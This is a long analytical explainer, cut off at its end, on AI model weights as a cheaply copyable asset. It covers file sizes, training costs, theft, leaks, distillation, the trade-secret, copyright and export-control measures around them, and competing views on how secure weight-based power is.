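# AI model weights as a copyable asset, and how secure the power built on them is

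## What model weights are and what it takes to copy them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A developer stores them as a file, and anyone with that file and the right code and chips can run the model. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs next to nothing. Outsiders can steal the file, pass it around, or approximate the model by training a second one on its outputs, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. People who study AI disagree about how secure a company's or government's power is when it rests on weights, and about who would gain if the weights got out.

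### How training produces the file

A language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Text goes in as numbers, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The program combines these numbers with the weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. The training software feeds in a passage, measures how far off the prediction was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, in a stage called pretraining. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits this second stage with teaching models to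 solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't require the original training text. In a study of how AI companies could secure their weights, the research organization RAND (2024) listed only two other things that someone with the file would need: compute, which is the processing power of suitable chips, and the architecture, which is the plan of layers into which the weights fit. An engineer can memorize that plan, and RAND thought a thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. Unless the holder has encrypted the file, it runs the same way for anyone who has a copy.

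### The size of one real file

Most leading developers keep their weights secret, so the best examples of very large weight files come from published models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* called it the first open model of that size and acknowledged that it still trailed the strongest closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

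The size of a model's weights depends on how many bits each weight takes up. K3's weights come in a 4-bit format, according to the model's documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, so its 2.8 trillion weights take up 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is somewhat bigger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, partly because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Copying it takes about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data center, and about three and a half hours on a fast home connection of one gigabit a second. It fits on a two-terabyte consumer drive.

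Copies can also be made smaller than the original. One day after the release, an outside user had compressed the text part of the model to about 2.7 bits per weight, despite not owning enough hardware to run the compressed version. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026) lists it at 865 gibibytes, roughly three-fifths of the original size.

RAND reasoned that large files help defenders, because files of a terabyte or more are easier to monitor and harder to smuggle out than small ones. The twenty-minute transfer time assumes an unrestricted connection that nobody is monitoring.

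### What the file costs to make

Moonshot has not revealed what K3 cost. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an account of the training by the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻, the company did not disclose the chips it used, the amount of training text, or the hours of chip time. Anthropic has disclosed a little more. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

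Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, offer a way to turn operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Their standard chip, Nvidia's H800, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of this and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. On these assumptions, 10²⁶ operations would take 80 to 190 million chip-hours and cost roughly $120 million to $560 million. Finishing in three months would require roughly 37,000 to 86,000 chips running day and night. Reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pretraining, so a model that relied heavily on it would cost more for the same number of operations. The estimate agrees with a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, in which the most expensive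 training runs reach hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, about ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

Even that understates the cost of developing a model, because much of the work comes before the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs' share was 23 and 12 percent. Anyone who obtains the weights file benefits from the earlier work without having paid for it.

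### Rivalry and excludability

Economists call a good rival if one party's use of it prevents another's, as with a barrel of oil, and non-rival if any number of parties can use it at once, as with a recipe. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) argued that rivalry is purely a matter of technology, while excludability depends on both technology and the legal system, so people can create or lose excludability. Romer's example was computer code, which is non-rival but which its owner can make excludable through a law against copying or through encryption and copy protection.

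Rival goods are usually excludable too. Romer (1990) argues in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* that possessing a rival good is enough to exclude others, as when the driver of a car keeps everyone else out of the seat. A parking space at a shopping center is an exception because it holds only one car at a time but is hard to reserve. Possessing a non-rival good excludes no one, so the owner needs a separate way to keep others from using it.

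The traditional foundations of power are rival, and weights are not:

| Asset | Can two parties use it at once? | What keeps others out | What the owner has after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | No | Occupation, fences, legal title | Nothing, unless the owner retakes it |
| Oil | No, and use destroys it | Control of wells and tanks | Less oil |
| An army | No, a soldier is in one place at a time | Command, pay, loyalty | Fewer soldiers |
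| Model weights | Yes, without limit | Computer security, encryption, law | The same weights, but no longer alone |

Weights differ most in the last column. A state that loses a province knows it and can try to win it back, but a developer whose weights someone has copied still has the originals, may not notice the copying, and cannot undo it if it does.

Theft still harms a developer that keeps its own copy of the weights, because the developer stands to lose exclusive control of them. Romer described a similar case, in which two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont threatened to reveal how it made Lycra and demanded $10 million. Du Pont would have gone on making Lycra either way, so the extortionists were charging it to remain the only company that knew how.

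Non-rivalry also works in the holder's favor. Romer contrasted a design with a skill such as the ability to add, which belongs to one person's body: training a second person costs as much as training the first. Armies and workforces are like that. With weights, the second copy needs only chips. Romer wrote output as F(A, X), where A stands for the non-rival inputs and X for the rival ones, and observed that

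F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

Multiplying the rival inputs, X, by λ multiplies output by λ, with no need to make A again. If A is the weights and X is the chips and everything else needed to run them, a holder with ten times as much X gets ten times the work from a single file. If A improves as well, output grows by more than that. The chips are rival because a chip busy with one request cannot serve another.

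Kimi K3 shows how quickly a developer can lose the ability to exclude others from a model. When Moonshot launched it on July 16, developers could use it through the company's service but could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Eleven days later Moonshot published the weights unchanged, and Willison found seven providers already selling access to the model, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot could then restrict use only through its license, which requires any business that sells access to models, and whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. How well such a clause protects Moonshot depends on whether a court will enforce it against the user in question.

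### Four ways a model's ability reaches others

Theft means taking a copy of the weights without the holder's consent, by breaking into a network or through an insider. The thief gets the complete model and, as RAND noted, can run it without the restrictions and monitoring the developer applies to customers. Usually only one party gets the stolen copy, and if it wants an advantage, it has good reason to guard the weights as closely as the original holder did.

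In a leak, the weights spread to the public or to many parties against the holder's wishes. A leak exposes the same content as a theft, but nobody ends up with exclusive use of it. RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing cases that involved Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

Developers of open weights publish the file, generally with code for running the model, documentation, and sometimes a technical report on the methods, none of which a thief would find in the file itself. They seldom include the training data, which is one reason "open weights" doesn't mean "open source". Restrictive licenses are another. Willison credited Moonshot with consistently using the term "open weights".

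Distillation reproduces part of a model's ability without copying its weights. The imitator asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This requires the imitator to have its own model to start from and chips to train it. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way. Whether distillation contributed much to Kimi K3 is disputed.

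### What the file does not contain

Someone with a perfect copy of the weights still lacks most of what made the original developer powerful. They lack the chips, and a model of K3's size needs data-center servers to run at any scale. They also lack the training data, although RAND considered the data less exclusive than the weights because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers.

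Algorithmic insight, the knowledge of how to train models better, sits in code, documents and people's heads. The file contains the end result of the developer's work but little information about the experiments that failed along the way. Some of this knowledge spreads without being stolen, however. Denain and Wu write that followers learn from leaders through publications, rumors, study of a model's behavior, and simply knowing that something is possible. The staff who have the insight are rival, like Romer's person who can add, because they can change employers but cannot work for both at once. Copying the file also doesn't bring the developer's customers, or the contracts and revenue that pay for the next round of training. Economists call such things complementary assets, meaning scarce things a firm needs to profit from an idea that others can copy.

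A copied model can also become outdated as its developer releases better versions. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, in late October 2026, with the weights to follow on November 4. Anyone still running the K3 weights from July was by then behind Moonshot's best model, less than three months after downloading them.

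### Five views and five questions

People draw different conclusions about power from these facts. Some think nobody can keep weights exclusive for long, because there are too many ways for them to get out and any one is enough. Others reply that exclusivity need only last as long as the lead matters, and that a serious security effort can protect the weights for that long. Another group thinks the weights themselves matter little, because power lies with whoever owns the chips and can train the next, stronger model. Others think copying mainly benefits the holder, who can run as many copies as its chips allow. And some regard theft and leaks as a check on power, because they keep any single company or state from having the strongest models to itself.

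Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

- Can a developer protect its weights from a determined thief, up to the intelligence service of a leading state?
- How close does distillation come to a real copy?
- What is a stolen model worth to a thief who has fewer chips than the victim?
- Does the failure of copy protection for software, films and music tell us what will happen to weights?
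- When weights did become public, who gained?

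## The view that weights cannot be kept exclusive for long

On this view, any lead that rests on weights is temporary. Its proponents may accept that a developer can protect its weights well this month or this year. But the developer has to stop every attempt to obtain them for as long as it wants to keep its lead, while an outsider needs to succeed only once. Better security therefore delays the loss but doesn't rule it out.

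### One copy is enough

A thief who copies the weights once has the whole model. The developer can then fix the weakness the thief used, but the fix protects only models trained afterwards.

Stealing the weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and it gets no signal when the copy runs on the thief's computers. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that no theft has occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 10 percent chance of theft each year and would notice half of all thefts. Each year there is a 90 percent chance of no theft, a 5 percent chance of a theft that sets off an alarm and a 5 percent chance of one that doesn't. After three years without an alarm, the chance that nobody has taken a copy is (90/95)³, or 85 percent, which leaves a 15 percent chance that someone has the weights without the developer knowing.

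Nobody can recall model weights once they have been published or leaked. In October 2026, Meta published an 816-billion-parameter model called Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four services that offer the weights for download and seven that sell access to the running model. Meta could ask all of them to remove the model, but it couldn't delete the copies that people had already downloaded. Those people wouldn't need a data center to use it, because two Apple desktop computers can run the whole model. If someone later found a dangerous ability in it, Meta could publish a safer version but couldn't make anyone switch.

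Finally, exposure grows with use. To earn money from a model, a developer has to run it, which means loading the weights onto many machines. Figures in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) imply that OpenAI's service for developers was handling about 20 trillion tokens a day at the end of March 2026, or more than 200 million a second. That takes a great many chips, and people to maintain them. A developer that kept its model on one isolated machine could serve few customers. The risk need not rise in proportion to the number of machines, since the same controls can cover thousands of them, but each new data center or cloud partner is another place where the weights could leak.

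### Zuckerberg's essay of July 2024

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this view part of his case for publishing weights in the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward." It came out in July 2024, the same month as Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model. Most of his reasons had nothing to do with theft. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), they included privacy, the safety that comes from many people examining a model, and improvements from outside developers.

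He used the theft argument to answer people who feared that open release would give China the most powerful models. He wrote that closing the models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". According to Time magazine, he argued that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it from stealing advanced weights. In his view, a world of closed models would therefore most likely leave the best ones with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups and universities went without.

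The argument is strongest against people who assume that closed weights are out of China's reach, and weaker as a case for publishing them. Most companies had poor security in 2024, but that doesn't show that they couldn't improve it. Theft is also slower and less certain than a download, and a thief may get an older model. The comparison considers only leading intelligence services and startups, but publication also supplies criminals and weaker states that could not have stolen the weights. A state that steals weights will probably keep them to itself.

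Time also published a reply arguing that, with catastrophic dangers in general, "offense needs only to get lucky once" while defenders need luck every time. This is similar to Zuckerberg's reasoning about security, but here it is an argument against open release. If one successful misuse could be a catastrophe, publishing the weights gives more people a chance to try.

Meta also had less to lose from publishing than its rivals. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, the Llama models brought Meta influence among developers, while competitors earned more by selling access to closed models. This helps explain why the argument came from Meta, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

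### What Meta has done since

Within a year Zuckerberg had become more guarded about open release. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta's new Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's promise that open models in the same family would follow.

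On August 10, 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it would also open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan described as its most advanced model on the market. The same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues for wide distribution mainly as a way to balance power. He told an interviewer that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The essay also proposes that leading developers share intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, with the government for use and review. If developers handed over the files themselves, the government's copy would also need protection before the model was even finished.

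Meta did publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but by then it had better models. In early September it brought out version 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On October 12 it released the Muse Wonder series, which it called "our most capable models" (Meta 2026, *Muse Wonder*), and kept those weights closed. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

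This fits poorly with the 2024 essay. If capable states will steal closed models anyway, then closing Muse Wonder mostly shuts out the startups and universities that Zuckerberg wanted to help. Wang's explanation makes sense only if Meta expects secrecy to achieve something. Meta now keeps its best model closed and publishes an older one once it has something better. It may have other motives for doing so. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, points out that the exemption for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act rewards this split. None of this shows that the theft argument is false, since a company can expect to lose its exclusivity and still profit from it in the meantime.

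Withholding a model also preserves less exclusivity when competitors publish models that are as good. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but behind the best Chinese ones. If Meta had kept it closed, anyone who wanted an open model of that quality could have downloaded a Chinese one.

### A version without a thief

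Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues argued that "nothing stays secret forever", even if nobody steals the weights. In their account, a leading company makes a discovery, uses it to build a much better model and releases that model to customers. Other developers then work out what changed and reproduce it, and distillation speeds them up. By their measure, the time open models take to catch up has roughly halved with each successive era of language models.

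If they are right, perfect security would not preserve a lead. But the followers are matching the model that opened the era, and by the time they do, the leader may have a better one. The same few companies can keep taking new leads even if each lead is temporary. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas and distilling models can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. It adds that the leaders could reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which would leave imitators with less to learn from. Restricting access in this way protects against distillation but much less against theft, because the weights are still stored on the developer's servers.

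### How small risks add up

The claim that weights will get out sooner or later is partly a claim about probability, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose that five developers hold equally good models, and that each has a 10 percent chance per year of losing its weights, independently of the others. An outsider who wants a model of that quality needs only one of the five to fail. With n developers, a yearly risk of p each, and t years,

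chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

For five developers this gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, in one year and 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent, in three. The 10 percent is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Yearly risk for each developer | One developer, three years | At least one of five, one year | At least one of five, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 54% |
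| 10% | 27% | 41% | 79% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 96% |

At 1 percent, all five would probably get through the three years without a loss. The 79 percent applies to a lead that five companies share. A company whose model is clearly better than everyone else's depends only on its own security, and at the same yearly risk its chance of a loss over three years is 27 percent, as the second column shows.

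It is also doubtful that the developers' risks are independent, because they use much of the same hardware and software, and a single flaw could expose several of them. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of a flaw that leads to the theft of all five developers' weights, and that separate risks keep each developer's total annual risk at 10 percent. The chance of at least one theft falls to 28 percent in a year and 62 percent over three years, but a thief who exploits the shared flaw gets five models instead of one.

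The developers' risks are unlikely to be equal. If four of them cut their annual risk to 1 percent and the fifth has a risk of 40 percent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 42 percent, almost the same as when all five had a risk of 10 percent. Four companies can spend heavily on security and do little to reduce the group's overall risk, because a rational thief would target the fifth.

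The formula also treats every loss as equally harmful and permanent, which is its biggest weakness as an argument about leads. Suppose each developer replaces its model every six months and a thief steals one file in a single raid. On average the raid comes halfway through the model's life, so the stolen copy stays current for another three months. At a 10 percent yearly risk of theft, a thief would have an up-to-date copy of a given developer's model about 2.5 percent of the time. For five developers, the chance that some thief has a current model at any given moment is about 12 percent, far below 79 percent. Developers may replace their models even more often than every six months. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic between them had recently released a new model every 51 days on average.

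An outdated model is good enough for some purposes. A rival needs the latest model to match the leader, but last year's may be all a criminal needs to break into poorly maintained computers. The 12 percent figure also holds only if the thief leaves after one theft. An intruder whom the developer hasn't noticed can wait for the next model and copy that too. If every successful intruder could stay inside indefinitely, the chance that one of them had a current model after three years would return to 79 percent.

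## The view that weights can stay exclusive for as long as it matters

Some people accept that a weights file may get out eventually and still think its holder's power is secure. A lead is valuable only until a rival builds an equally good model, so a developer needs to keep its file secret for months rather than forever. In the meantime, it can earn money from the model without giving the file to anyone.

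### Selling answers and keeping the file

A company that sells a film or a computer game has to give every buyer a copy and rely on copy protection and the courts to stop buyers from passing it on. The developer of a closed model sells only answers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a customer of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets a reply, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The customer can copy the reply, but can't use that copy to generate answers to new questions.

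A developer can also withdraw a model whose weights it has not released. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and a more capable model, Mythos 5, from every customer worldwide within hours of a government order. Meta could not do the same with Muse Spark Open, because it cannot delete the copies people have downloaded.

Developers earn money by serving their models, but doing so exposes the models to theft and distillation. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, American developers spend billions on training compute and try to recover the money through subscriptions and usage fees, which works only if the abilities they sell stay largely proprietary.

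### How many months are enough

Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese models and the leading American ones at about seven months since 2023. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek said its V4 model trailed the frontier by three to six months. If rivals will match a model in seven months, keeping its weights secret after that adds little to the lead. A developer is also more likely to avoid theft for a few months than for a few years. At a yearly theft risk of 20 percent, which is high, it has an 88 percent chance of avoiding theft for seven months, compared with 51 percent for three years. Even at a yearly risk of 50 percent, its chance of avoiding theft for seven months is two in three.

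The seven-month gap was measured while Chinese companies were already distilling American models, so it accounts for some copying but not for regular theft of the weights, which could bring the gap close to zero. The developer also has to finish a better model before the seven months are up, and then protect that one too.

States have kept valuable secrets for much longer. During the Second World War, Britain read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Thousands of people worked on them at Bletchley Park, yet the British public learned the story only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, leaked decrypted messages to the Soviet Union. But Germany never found out that Britain was reading its messages and went on using Enigma until its defeat, so Britain kept its advantage over Germany for as long as it needed it.

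Other secrets stayed exclusive for only a few years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, gave the design to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949, four years after the first American test. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a new method of encryption. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the same method in 1977, so the agency had it to itself for only four years. Weights are also harder to isolate than any of these secrets, because a developer has to run them continuously to serve the public.

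### Trade-secret law and the Ding case

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The weights of a closed model fit this definition well. The owner doesn't have to register them, and the protection has no expiry date. But competitors may legally discover the same information independently or work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully. The protection also ends once the information becomes generally known. After a wide leak, the developer could sue the leaker but would probably have no trade secret left to enforce against everyone else.

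The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, shows how the law works against an insider. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the hardware and software Google uses to train large models, and some contained chip designs. The case was therefore about the means of making weights, not the weights themselves. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

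In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of such evidence and upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received 12 months in total. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing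 the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

This case was easy in some ways because Ding was an employee within reach of an American court, but 44 months still passed between the first uploads and the verdict. That is more than six times the seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. If Ding had taken weights, they would have been obsolete long before the trial. Prosecution can deter other insiders, but a one-year sentence may not deter someone who hopes to found a company on what they steal.

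The government has also sanctioned companies connected to Ding. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023 provides for sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department first used it in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). On October 19 it sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a startup program that had invested seed money in Zhisuan, as well as three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network reports that Americans may no longer invest in these entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. These restrictions mainly hurt startups that want American capital.

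### Copyright

Copyright would be more useful after a leak, because it survives publication, but courts haven't settled whether it covers weights. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and no engineer chooses the value of any particular weight. A developer could reply that people chose the data, the architecture and the training method, and that the weights resemble a program compiled from human-written code. The money spent on training wouldn't help its case, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone doesn't qualify a work for copyright.

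Developers also have a reason not to insist that copyright protects their weights. Authors have sued them for training on books without permission, and a developer that called its weights a creative work derived from the training text would make those suits harder to defend. Meta did send takedown notices based on copyright after its LLaMA model leaked in 2023, but a website can obey such a notice without any court deciding whether the claim is sound. Doubt about copyright also weakens licenses for open weights, such as Moonshot's. Without copyright, a license is only a contract, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to it.

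### Terms of service and the memorandum of April 2026

Leading developers' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. These terms are the most direct legal barrier to distillation, but they bind only those who accepted them, and a developer can enforce them only if it knows whom to sue. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude. According to Just Security, when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

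Other laws might fill the gap. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a great many insurance quotes from a public website could count as trade-secret theft, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could make a similar argument about millions of answers extracted from its model. But an article in Just Security says that whether such answers qualify as trade secrets is a novel question, and that charges of unauthorized computer access might fit better because the accounts were fraudulent. Either way, prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

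In late April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. It promised four things:

- to share information about the attacks with developers
- to help companies coordinate against them
- to help develop best practices for detecting and stopping them
- to "explore a range of measures" for holding the perpetrators accountable

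None of this prohibits anything. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with their host governments and sent a formal complaint to Beijing. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander". Uren judged the steps reasonable but too weak to stop distillation, and compared them to the ineffective American response to two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft.

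Just Security proposes going further in stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them. A new executive order would then let the government bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training. If the companies persisted, the last stage would bar Americans from dealing with them at all. Commerce listed another Chinese developer, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, but the company has continued to release models. Just Security concedes that listed Chinese companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks, and that Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

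### Export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which for the first time put model weights on the list of technologies that need an export license. The new category, 4E091, covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, except those less advanced than the best open model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule.

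According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold, so the rule would have left their weights uncontrolled.

In the next attempt, the Commerce Department issued no rule but sent Anthropic a letter on June 12, 2026, requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a tester had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which the government's side described as enabling a cyberweapon and Anthropic described as exposing a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

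The order rested on the idea that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model. Harvard Law Review questions this. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology is an export only if it "releases" the technology, and a customer who reads an answer hasn't received the model. The regulations also don't treat handing over a compiled program as a release of this kind, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens the objection Commerce could raise, that a customer might distill the model. Copying the weights to a foreigner would probably count as a release.

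As Rozenshtein notes, weights are the part of a model that best fits export control law, but they never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff. A control on access would affect customers, but export rules haven't traditionally covered software that foreigners use remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend those rules to remote use of controlled technology. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where inspectors can track physical goods by serial number and visit the places that store them. With an online model, inspectors have little to track beyond an email address and an internet address.

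On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft does not cover the kind of access that the American order tried to control. It also exempts technology that is already public, which would include the Kimi K3 weights, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source releases.

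| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret law | In force | Insiders and companies within reach of US courts |
| Copyright in weights | Unsettled | Possibly anyone who copies them, if courts accept it |
| Terms of service | In force | Customers whom the developer can identify and sue |
| Sanctions over the Google theft | In force since October | Americans who would invest in five Chinese entities |
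| White House memorandum on distillation | Policy only | Nobody directly |
| US export category for weights, 4E091 | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Nobody |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on June 30 | Nobody |
| Chinese controls on AI technologies | Draft, but exporters must register listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) | Developers in China |

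### A state that already has a copy

The main objection to relying on these measures is that they work only on people who have something to lose in the country that imposes them. An intelligence service that has copied a weights file doesn't need an export license, American investors or an account with the developer. No court can make it delete the file, and the developer may not know who copied it.

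Individuals are sometimes easier to prosecute than governments. American prosecutors accuse Xu Zewei of belonging to the Chinese hacking group Silk Typhoon and have charged him over attacks on Microsoft's email software in 2021. Italian police arrested him four years later while he was on vacation in Milan, and Italy extradited him to the United States in 2026. Such arrests may discourage other hackers from traveling, but they don't recover stolen data.

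Law can do more against a foreign company than against a foreign state. A company that built products on stolen weights would have to hide this from customers, cloud providers and investors in countries whose courts might act on it. The law therefore protects a developer's revenue better than it protects one country's lead over another. Someone who cares mainly about the market can reasonably accept this section's view, but someone worried about a rival government has much less reason to.

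Britain couldn't have sued Germany over Enigma either, but it used the Official Secrets Act to bind its own staff, who were most likely to give the secret away. Trade-secret law and contracts can likewise bind a developer's employees and the data centers that host its models, but the developer has to rely on its technical defenses against a state's hackers.

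## The view that power lies in chips and in the ability to train the next model

A state that copies a weights file gets only that model, while the developer goes on to train the next one. Some people therefore worry less about the file than about what a developer needs to keep producing better models, mainly chips, but also skilled staff, data, and customers whose payments fund the work.

### A stock and a flow

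Economists call an amount that exists at one moment a stock, and an amount per month or year a flow. A developer's finished models are a stock, and the improvement it adds each month by training successors is a flow. Stealing a model raises the thief's stock once but doesn't change the thief's own rate of improvement, unless the stolen model can help with research.

An invented example shows why the rate of improvement matters more in the long run. Suppose a leading developer improves its best model by one point a month on some scale of ability, and two rivals start six points behind. One of them, the thief, copies the leader's weights but can't train anything better. The other, the builder, steals nothing and improves as fast as the leader, so it stays six points behind. The thief draws level on the day of the theft, but it is six points behind after six months and twelve points behind after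 a year.

Real thieves may do better than this one. A thief with some chips can train the stolen model further, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. The arithmetic also matters less for an intruder who stays in the network and copies each new model, or for a criminal who needs a model for a single attack. The argument is about lasting advantage and applies best to a thief who can do little training and gets in only once.

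### Who profits when an idea is easy to copy

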